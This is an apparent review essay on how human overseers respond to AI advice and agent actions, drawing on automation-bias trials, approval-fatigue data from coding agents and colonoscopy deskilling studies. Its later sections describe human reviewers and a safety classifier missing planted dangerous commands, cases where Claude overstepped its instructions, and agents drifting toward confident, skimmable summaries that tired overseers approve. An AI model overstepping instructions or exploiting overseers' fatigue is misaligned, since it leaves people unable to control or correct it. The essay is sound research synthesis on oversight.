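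| Ben | 95 (50 missed, 45 false overrides) | 275 (250 missed, 25 false overrides) |

When half the outputs are wrong, as in many experiments, Ana does better than Ben. When 10% are wrong, she still catches more errors than he does, but she causes twice as many wrong decisions as there would be with no overseer. Given how well she can tell right outputs from wrong ones, she would make the fewest wrong decisions, about 82 in 1,000, by objecting to only 32% of the wrong outputs and under 2% of the right ones. Because she would then accept most of the wrong outputs, her behavior would look a lot like overtrust to an observer.

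Counting decisions treats all mistakes as equally bad. If missing an error did ten times as much harm as rejecting a right output, Ana would again be the better overseer when 10% of outputs are wrong. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) argues that how much evidence a person should require depends on the payoffs and on what the machine has just reported. Some deference to a good tool is therefore correct, and a person looking for bleeds should need less evidence of one after the tool has flagged the scan than after it has cleared it.

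Sensitivity and the criterion call for different remedies. A general warning that a system makes mistakes contains no information about which outputs are wrong, so its direct effect is on the criterion. Rewards or blame for objecting also act directly on the criterion. Sensitivity improves when the overseer has better evidence, more skill or more time to look. Explanations can help if they make an answer easier to check. A warning can also raise sensitivity, but only if it gets people to look harder. Complacency lowers sensitivity because a person who looks less has less evidence.

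### Professionals who receive wrong advice

A mammography study that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023 is the best-known early experiment with medical AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

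Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped a great deal, but even the very experienced got most mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between the figures for right and wrong suggestions combines the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice.

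*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made participants significantly less accurate than they were without advice. The comparison with unaided work separates the harm caused by the advice from mistakes they would have made anyway.

More recent trials have used language models, which give their advice in fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional access to recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

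Physicians who received the error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, they lowered those scores by about 28 points. The physicians didn't have to look at the advice, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

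An earlier trial provides evidence against overtrust. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which 50 physicians worked through similar cases, and half of the physicians had access to a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. Nobody had sabotaged the advice in this trial, yet the physicians barely benefited from it. They may have distrusted the model's good answers or asked it the wrong questions.

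These results are consistent if doctors have trouble telling right advice from wrong, and so follow some wrong advice and ignore some right advice. A study that tests only deliberately wrong advice will find the first mistake, while one that uses an accurate model's unaltered advice will mostly find the second.

### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports the largest recent set of experiments on one-off AI advice. Shaw and Nave propose that people sometimes adopt an AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny, which they call "cognitive surrender". They distinguish this from ordinary delegation, such as using a calculator, in which people keep thinking about the problem as a whole.

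In three experiments, 1,372 people attempted seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer that a little thought should correct. They could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with equal confidence.

In the first experiment, people without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. People with access answered 71.0% correctly when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

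The 79.8% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence. People working alone also got more than half of their answers wrong, and the puzzles are designed to draw people to the same wrong answer that the chatbot gave. Some of the people counted as following the bad advice would have made the same mistake without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, though it includes puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot.

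It is also unclear whether people were wrong to rely on the chatbot. If they relied on it just as much at other error rates, access would raise their overall accuracy whenever the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time, and they would score about 69% with a chatbot that was right on 95% of the puzzles. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible, but worry that people may not know when or why they have deferred. However, the experiments mainly recorded answers and confidence, so it is hard to tell someone who thought hard and found the wrong answer convincing from someone who didn't think.

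The third experiment tested whether people would do better if they had a reason to check. People in one group received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also accepted more of its right answers, so they hadn't simply become more suspicious.

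The control group rejected 20.0% of wrong answers and 12.4% of right ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.3 and a c of about 1.0. With rewards and feedback, people rejected 42.3% of wrong answers and 7.8% of right ones, for a d′ of about 1.2 and a c of about 0.8. So most of the improvement was in telling wrong answers from right ones, though people still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. These signal detection estimates are rough, since they pool many people and cover only the puzzles on which someone opened the chatbot.

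Shaw and Nave changed pay and feedback together, so their results can't show which mattered more. In a separate experiment, a 30-second limit per puzzle reduced accuracy whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

### When people reject good advice

People often reject advice that would help them, so overtrust can't fully explain how they respond to advice. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey called one version of this "algorithm aversion". They found that people became less willing to rely on a statistical model's forecasts after seeing it make mistakes, even when it was more accurate than the human alternative.

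Automation bias and algorithm aversion are compatible. The aversion experiments showed participants the model's errors, whereas someone who accepts a wrong diagnosis in a written case usually doesn't learn that it was wrong. People who trust a system too much may therefore start to trust it too little after seeing it make a mistake, but this doesn't always happen. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, participants who received feedback followed more of the chatbot's right answers than the control group did.

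People can trust AI advice too much and too little in the same task. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants saw an AI's predictions. Participants gave the predictions too little weight, largely because they overestimated the precision of their own information. But they also put in less effort when the AI was confident. An overseer who behaved this way would give confident predictions less thought and still not benefit fully from them.

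Students who used ChatGPT for quiz problems also erred mostly by distrusting it. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) counted 46 attempts out of about 315 in which students ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly, and only 13 in which they followed an incorrect suggestion to a wrong answer. These are counts rather than rates, and if the suggestions were usually correct, students had many more chances to reject a good one than to accept a bad one. The same would be true of most tools a workplace would want to buy.

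The content of advice can matter as much as its source. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow algorithmic advice when it fits a stereotype. According to Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no general automation bias, but they did find that participants were more likely to follow a negative assessment if it concerned someone from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

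In signal detection terms, such an overseer may have a different criterion for each group. For example, an overseer might object to 70% of wrongful rejections of majority applicants but only 30% of wrongful rejections of minority applicants. If both groups have the same number of wrongful rejections, the average is 50%, and an audit that looked only at the average would miss the discrimination.

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach ran an online hiring experiment in which 260 people could edit scores that supposedly came from an algorithm. Some participants received racially biased scores, and when asked directly, about 60% of them hadn't noticed the bias. Those with more negative attitudes towards the people being judged were more likely to miss it. Yet participants with biased scores made more changes than those with unbiased ones. People can apparently correct individual errors without recognising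 a pattern. That helps some applicants, but a recruiter who hasn't seen the pattern can't report it to anyone who could fix the algorithm.

### Harsh grades from an AI

An experiment with Greek teachers shows how much deference can depend on the direction of an error. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (*PNAS Nexus*), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) randomly assigned 1,339 teachers to review one piece of student work that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. They told each teacher that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI system.

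The mark was always wrong. It was too low in the harsh version, where the student had answered four of five items correctly and deserved an 8, and too high in the lenient version, where the student had answered one correctly and deserved a 2. A checklist showed which answers were right, so a teacher could work out the fair mark fairly easily. The researchers measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one.

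When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if it was labelled as coming from an AI. Their marks were on average 1.59 points from the fair mark with an AI label and 1.39 with a human label, a difference of about 14%. The paper reports a 22% difference, based on a regression that adjusts for teachers' characteristics and puts the effect of the label at 0.30 points. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference.

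An average error of 1.39 points is large in itself, since a teacher who left the mark unchanged would have been 3 points off. In the lenient version, the average error was above 1.8 points under either label. Teachers fell well short of fully correcting the mark even when they thought a colleague had given it, so the AI label accounted for a fairly small part of the error. The same teachers may well be poor at overseeing human graders.

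Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let harsh AI marks stand because they saw the AI as competent and responsible. This explanation is less certain than the main result because the teachers answered questions about the grader only after choosing their own marks. They also rated human graders as more able than the AI in both versions. On average, they were slightly unwilling to let AI grade at all, so people can evidently defer to AI even when they express distrust of it in a survey.

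The extra deference appeared mainly among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. Some of these differences between groups were uncertain, but they are a reason not to assume that people who are comfortable with AI will oversee it well. Experience in reading the images, which is a different kind of expertise from confidence with technology, protected radiologists from overtrusting AI advice.

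Every mark in the experiment was wrong, so it couldn't measure how often teachers would object to correct marks (the false-alarm rate). Without that rate, the results can't show whether the AI label made teachers look less carefully or made them less willing to object. They also can't show whether teachers would have left more correct marks alone if those marks had been labelled as an AI's.

### From the experiment to the workplace

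Wrong advice is much more common in these experiments than most buyers would tolerate. The advice was wrong in 30% of the later mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' study, half of the cases for the misled physicians in Pakistan, and all of the Greek marks. But real tools can also perform badly. The CT tool that Fang and colleagues tested misread about 20% of scans.

A high error rate probably distorts the results in two ways. Participants who notice that the system is often wrong may become wary, so an experiment could understate how much people defer to a tool that is nearly always right. The researchers also exploit trust that people developed elsewhere. A physician who has found ChatGPT reliable has no particular reason to expect half of its recommendations to contain deliberate errors. Following a faulty recommendation shows that the physician is vulnerable to a bad answer, but not that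 they generally trust the tool too much.

Stakes are also lower in experiments. Nobody is harmed by a wrong answer to a puzzle, and completing the Greek survey earned a donation of 50 euro cents to charity. Professionals are probably more careful when a patient could suffer. But they also have queues, interruptions and managers who want cases closed. The 44 physicians in one experiment had none of these pressures and had over 12 minutes for each written case.

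Delayed or missing feedback is a harder problem. The improvement in Shaw and Nave's third experiment depended partly on telling people immediately whether they were right. Radiologists and recruiters often find out late or never. An experiment without feedback may therefore resemble their jobs more closely, which would make the discouraging results from control groups more relevant.

Written cases also leave out much of a doctor's work. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies have used static cases or structured tasks rather than real-time consultations. A doctor with a real patient can ask another question or order another test, which might expose a wrong suggestion. The Greek checklist, by contrast, made errors easier to find than they would be in ordinary grading.

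Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures such as trust, reliance and accuracy on the AI's own task often fail to show when a system is useful to clinicians. For instance, a doctor might ignore a correct prediction because it wouldn't change the treatment. A study of reliance would count this as a mistake, even though it doesn't harm the patient.

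The direction of the effect is therefore much more certain than its size. Randomised experiments in several countries and professions have found that bad advice shifts decisions towards the wrong answer. Estimating the harm would require knowing how often the advice is wrong in practice, how often doctors consult it, and what happens to the patient afterwards, so multiplying a 14-point loss by the number of doctors who use language models would not give a sensible figure.

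### Warnings, training and accountability

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in 2010 that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. Later results are more mixed, and some methods seem to reduce the bias.

Warning people about possible AI errors can make them check more. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose among job applicants using an AI dashboard. Participants who were told about possible system errors checked the information more thoroughly than those who received only general information. People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, although more careful people may both check more and choose better. Telling participants that they were responsible for the decision didn't increase checking.

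Kupfer and colleagues report that, in earlier flight simulations, making people accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. A sentence about responsibility in the instructions may be too weak to have the same effect, especially if nobody will ask people to justify their choices. The effect also depends on what people are accountable for. People who are blamed only for missed errors have a reason to object to almost all advice, whereas the Polish employment advisers had a reason to accept it because their managers discouraged overrides. Both arrangements change how often people object without making them better at spotting errors. Accountability for accuracy is more promising because it penalises both accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice.

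Adding a second person is not an obvious solution. In another flight simulation, crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone.

Short lessons about AI have had uneven results. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave some high school students a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails. The students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations, and the text did not reduce this rate. According to a University of Warwick summary of the study, the text may also have made students ignore more of the correct recommendations. If so, students who read it rejected more good advice without rejecting more bad advice, and became worse at telling the two apart.

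Other training has had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy intervention improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. Kupfer and colleagues review older experiments on controlling industrial processes, in which people who experienced the system's errors during training relied on it less afterwards. For the CT tool, this would mean having radiologists practise on scans it had misread, mixed with enough correctly read ones that they didn't learn to distrust everything. The physicians in Pakistan were still vulnerable after 20 hours of training, but everyone in that trial was trained, so the trial didn't measure how much worse they would have done without it.

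The most encouraging trial gave doctors a rating of the AI's advice on each case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) had 72 physicians trained in AI diagnose six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had deliberately put serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. One randomly assigned group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families.

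Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested the cues together, so it can't show which of them helped. The benchmark figure was the same for every case, so it could mainly affect how willing physicians were to object. The traffic light could also help them see which recommendations to doubt, as long as the three models didn't share ChatGPT's mistakes.

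## What happens to overseers over long sessions and years of use?

The physicians who saw traffic lights next to ChatGPT's advice had only six cases to diagnose. A developer using a coding agent may have to answer dozens or even hundreds of approval prompts in a day, each for a single action such as running a command or changing a file. The prompts protect the developer only if he or she gives later ones about as much attention as the first.

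### Why attention fades

During the Second World War, Norman Mackworth noticed that radar operators detected less the longer they watched their screens, as *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* recounts. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, which *Examining the Role of Task Requirements* defines as a fall in the probability of detecting critical events as time on the task increases. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) counts it among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, although researchers still disagree about its cause after more than 75 years.

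Overload and underload theories, both described in *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination*, try to explain why people's attention declines during long monitoring sessions. In overload theories, monitoring uses up a limited supply of attention faster than the supply can recover. In underload theories, the work is so undemanding that people start to respond automatically and their attention lapses. Breaks should help if the problem is overload, but people may need a better reason to pay attention if it is underload. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* reports that the prospect of payment can reduce the decline, as underload theories predict.

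In vigilance experiments, people watch a long, repetitive stream for rare critical events. Reviewing a coding agent's approval prompts is a similar task. Nearly every action the agent proposes is harmless, the prompts look alike, and each one interrupts the developer's thinking. Clicking "approve" dismisses the prompt, and usually nothing bad happens. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue".

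### One dangerous command among the safe ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how people handle these prompts. A research vendor supplied 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which did not run even if approved.

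The testers stopped the command 143 times (13.6%). Early in a session they stopped about 17% of the commands, and after 50 or more prompts they stopped about 5%. Anthropic's classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block an action, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate stayed flat as sessions went on.

The decline looks like a vigilance decrement, but it explains little of the failure. If the testers had kept up their early rate of 17%, they would have stopped about 179 commands, only 36 more than they did, and would still have approved about 870. Many may have already been in the habit of clicking through prompts, or may not have recognised the command as dangerous. The decline is also a little uncertain because each tester saw just one planted command. The early and late figures therefore come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been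 quick to approve all along.

The testers also caught very little that the classifier missed. They stopped six of the 116 commands that it allowed. Blocking every command that either the testers or the classifier rejected would have raised the total from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, show a similar reluctance to object in ordinary use. They approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone proves little, because if one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. The settings users choose are stronger evidence. As of June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to let almost any code run. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Users do,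 however, reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

Telling people to be more suspicious of prompts probably wouldn't be enough. If the testers refused safe prompts as often as ordinary users do, 3% of the time, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.8. Someone with that sensitivity who stopped 65% of dangerous commands would also refuse about 35% of safe ones, and the agent would get little done. This calculation assumes the testers were all alike. If a few of them read every prompt and the rest read none, getting more people to read would help a lot.

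Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was making auto mode, in which the classifier replaces most prompts, the default for many customers. Testers also had little reason to be careful, because they lost nothing if a command wiped a codebase built for the study, and Anthropic mentions no reward for catching such a command. Developers who could lose their own work, or their employer's database, would presumably check commands more carefully. The study can't show how much better they would do, but they would have to improve a great deal to close a gap of 75 percentage points.

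The classifier may also do worse outside the study. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had overstepped its instructions, it missed 17%, usually because it detected the danger but misclassified the user as having consented. Anthropic conceded then that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. Few of the testers seem to have reviewed actions that carefully. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

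### Defects that pass the tests

*Looks Fine to Me* gave people an easier job in one respect. Its 36 participants each completed only six short Python tasks, in which they reviewed finished code and could take their time, run the code, edit it and question the agent. The tasks came in two rounds of three. Each round had one task where the agent's code was correct, one where it had a defect that the supplied checks caught, and one where it had a silent defect that they missed. The instructions said that the checks covered only basic functionality.

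Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix it (79%), they rated their confidence afterward at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking them whether the code was ready would usually not have revealed the problem.

Most of them did check. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did something beyond running the supplied checks, but often it couldn't have revealed the defect. In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again wouldn't expose this, and neither would a sensible-looking test with a cancelled charge. A charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants produced revealing evidence of this sort in 35 tasks, recognised what it meant in 30 and fixed the defect in 26. (They fixed the other two defects by other routes.)

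So attention was only part of the problem. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Programming skill seems to have mattered more than experience supervising AI agents, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

A visible failure may have made people more alert for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If this effect is real, a single correct task was enough to end it. But the 11 tasks came from six people, and some defects were far harder than others, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The difference remained after adjusting for difficulty, but the researchers treat it as suggestive.

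People can apparently get better at oversight within a session if they learn what they missed. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first three solutions turned out. They checked about as often as before, but more of their checks could expose the defect, and they interpreted the evidence better. Practice on the tasks may account for some of this improvement. The testers who approved a dangerous command didn't get this kind of feedback, because they saw nothing go wrong.

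### What developers check

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, nearly all of whom used coding agents several times a week or more. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent carried out a task. They wrote standing instructions, listed actions the agent must never take, drafted plans with it and split large tasks into small ones that they could test separately. Afterwards, they reviewed the code. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning.

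How carefully the developers reviewed code depended on what it was for. One approved every line of serious software because colleagues would ask how it worked, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Reviewing was slow because the developers hadn't written the code, and after each fix they had to recheck everything the agent might have changed.

Dhanorkar and colleagues identify four shortcuts that developers took to cope with this. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything odd. When the work involved an unfamiliar language or library, they trusted the agent, sometimes after checking that a second agent agreed.

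These shortcuts are reasonable ways to save effort, and Dhanorkar and colleagues describe them as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. But developers who trust the tests will miss silent defects. When they also trust the agent on unfamiliar work, they check least where they are least able to spot a mistake.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and the developers mostly gave their agents small tasks. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents could do much less on their own than they can now. People who leave an agent running for hours have more to review, so they probably rely on shortcuts at least as much.

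### The ironies of automation

A developer can recover from a dull afternoon with rest, but losing the ability to judge the work would be harder to reverse. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discussed how automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operators instead of eliminating them. Designers typically automated the routine work and left the operator responsible for abnormal conditions.

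Routine work kept operators in practice and aware of what the plant was doing. Once automation does that work, they get less experience but still have to handle the hardest cases. When a fault occurs, they must step in while out of practice and with little idea of what led up to it. More reliable automation doesn't remove the difficulty, because operators then intervene less often and get even less practice.

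A radiologist who reads every scan stays in practice, even with a CT tool. If a hospital let the tool clear most scans unread, its radiologists would mainly see flagged or doubtful scans and would see fewer normal brains. After some years, they might become worse at spotting the faint bleeds that the tool misses.

### Did AI make endoscopists worse?

Deskilling is the loss of a person's ability to do or judge a task after a machine takes it over. The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

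Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction with those in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged over 27 years of experience.

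A before-and-after comparison can't separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes, and a lot else changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so busier doctors may have had less time to look. The detection rate also fell most at the centre where it had been highest, which would happen if that high rate had been partly luck. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge all of this. The decline remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex.

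Another reason for doubt is that when the same doctors used AI in the same months, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. That is better than their unaided rate of 22.4%, but still below the 28.4% they had achieved before AI was introduced. If the tool had only weakened their unaided work, their assisted work should have been at least as good as before. Either the tool harmed their performance more than its assistance could make up for, or something unrelated lowered both rates.

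It is also unlikely that nineteen experienced doctors forgot within three months how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on the tool made them less motivated and focused when it was off. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes around the image less when AI was on. A habit like that could form quickly and might also disappear quickly.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested how doctors perform after they stop using AI. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The study measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with those from the Polish study. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

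| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The tool helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse after using it than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may wear off once the tool is removed, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegians had stopped.

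The two studies may disagree less than they seem to, because a modest fall in adenoma detection would fit both. The Polish data are compatible with a fall of 11% to 47% in the odds of finding an adenoma. The Norwegian data are compatible with a fall of up to 24% among the experienced doctors, or a small rise. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors also had well over a year's extra practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

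A third study found evidence against deskilling. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, reports that Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years, using more than 4,700 matched examinations. Detection rates without AI didn't decline, and doctors who started with high rates improved. However, the tool's developers were on the research team, and three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. For now, the fear that AI causes lasting deskilling is more prominent than the evidence warrants. But none of these studies followed people who had handed over a whole task for a decade, which is closer to what Bainbridge had in mind.

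### Does overseeing an agent wear out the overseer?

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person supervising an agent has to pursue their own goal, follow a long, fast stream of actions, and judge each request as an expert would. This is tiring in the short run. Over time, relying on the agent also deprives them of the practice that made them able to judge it.

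Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe a possible feedback loop that could worsen overseers' inattention. Companies train and evaluate agents partly on whether users approve of what they do, and tired users tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim. Training on those approvals would then produce more such summaries, even if nobody intended it, and make the next user less likely to look closely. They suggest testing for the loop by checking whether an agent's style changes as its overseers tire.

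Their case is stronger for long sessions than for years of use. The approval figures and the planted commands support their claims about fatigue. For the long-term loss of skill, they rely on developers' own reports, a study of brain activity during essay writing, and research on older kinds of automation. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks permission to act. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up.

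A different reply is that some skills may safely lapse. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation" and compare it with the arrival of calculators and autopilots. A doctor who no longer has to search every frame for adenomas might take more care to expose the whole bowel lining. They consider this reallocation unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the automation is absent, degraded or misleading.

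An overseer can safely lose only the skills that nobody needs for checking the system or taking over from it, and many skills don't meet that condition. Someone who uses a calculator can forget long division because calculators hardly ever give wrong answers. But a radiologist uses the same skill to find a faint bleed and to notice that the CT tool has missed one, so they need to keep that skill for as long as they oversee the tool. A developer can forget the exact syntax of a deletion command but still needs to be able to tell which files it would delete.

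Organisations can try to preserve overseers' remaining skills by scheduling practice. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods of routine work or simulation with the AI turned off, and separate records of performance with and without it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi want overseers to do the underlying task unaided at regular intervals, take mandatory breaks and rotate between jobs.

The Polish study gives some reason to doubt this advice. After the doctors got the AI tool, they still did 648 of 1,382 examinations without it, which is far more unaided practice than most schedules would provide. If the decline was deskilling, working without AI nearly half the time didn't prevent it, and practice may need to include feedback on what the doctor missed, as the second round of the coding study did. But little of the decline may have been deskilling.

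Keeping separate records is sensible, but they won't reveal much about individual doctors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22% in one doctor's rate, a hospital would need about 800 of that doctor's unaided examinations from before the change and 800 from after it. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 each in the first period. A department could pool its figures, but then it wouldn't know which doctors need help.

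Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also propose planting known errors, or "canaries", in an agent's output and giving reviewers a break or more training when they miss one. This measures performance directly, without relying on reviewers to notice their own tiredness. It would also make errors more common, which might keep reviewers alert. But if one correct task can undo the effect of a visible failure, the canaries would have to be frequent. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the results to judge reviewers' performance.

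### Why people reject plans

Claude Code's users reject plans 13 times as often as they reject single actions, so people who click through prompts evidently do read some of what the agent shows them. Plans come up less often because each one covers many actions. A plan describes in ordinary language how the agent would reach the user's goal, so the user can judge it without decoding a command. Users also see the plan before the work starts, when changing course is easy. The developers in the interviews gave this as their reason for putting effort into planning.

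The 39% doesn't show that people catch dangerous plans. Users probably rejected many plans because they preferred another approach or had forgotten to mention something. To find out, someone would have to plant a harmful step in a plan and count how many people noticed, as the vendor did with single commands. An agent can also depart from a sound plan, so the user who approved it still needs some way to check, possibly with other software, that the agent followed it.

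Even so, a company would probably do better to direct its employees' limited attention to plans and the few irreversible actions than to hundreds of separate prompts. Attention alone won't be enough if the employees no longer know the work. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a developer who had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language the developer hadn't known a month earlier. The developer had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted to being no judge of Go.

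## When do people and AI do better together than apart?

A developer who reviews code in an unfamiliar language may miss an agent's mistakes and may "correct" lines that were already right. Review raises accuracy only if the reviewer fixes more errors than they introduce.

Suppose an AI system is right on 900 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer checks them all. The reviewer notices 50 of the 100 errors, corrects 40 of them, and replaces the other ten with different wrong answers. The reviewer also overrides 10% of the right answers, which creates 90 new errors. That leaves 850 right answers (900 + 40 − 90), so accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. The reviewer could point to 40 corrected mistakes, even though the AI system would have been more accurate alone.

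With 40 corrections, review breaks even at 40 false overrides, or about 4.4% of the 900 right answers. More generally, let a be the system's accuracy, k the share of its wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its right outputs that they wrongly override. Review raises accuracy if:

k × (1 − a) > f × a

This holds whenever a is below k / (k + f). For the reviewer in the example, that threshold is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. They would improve any system that is right less than 80% of the time and worsen any that is right more often.

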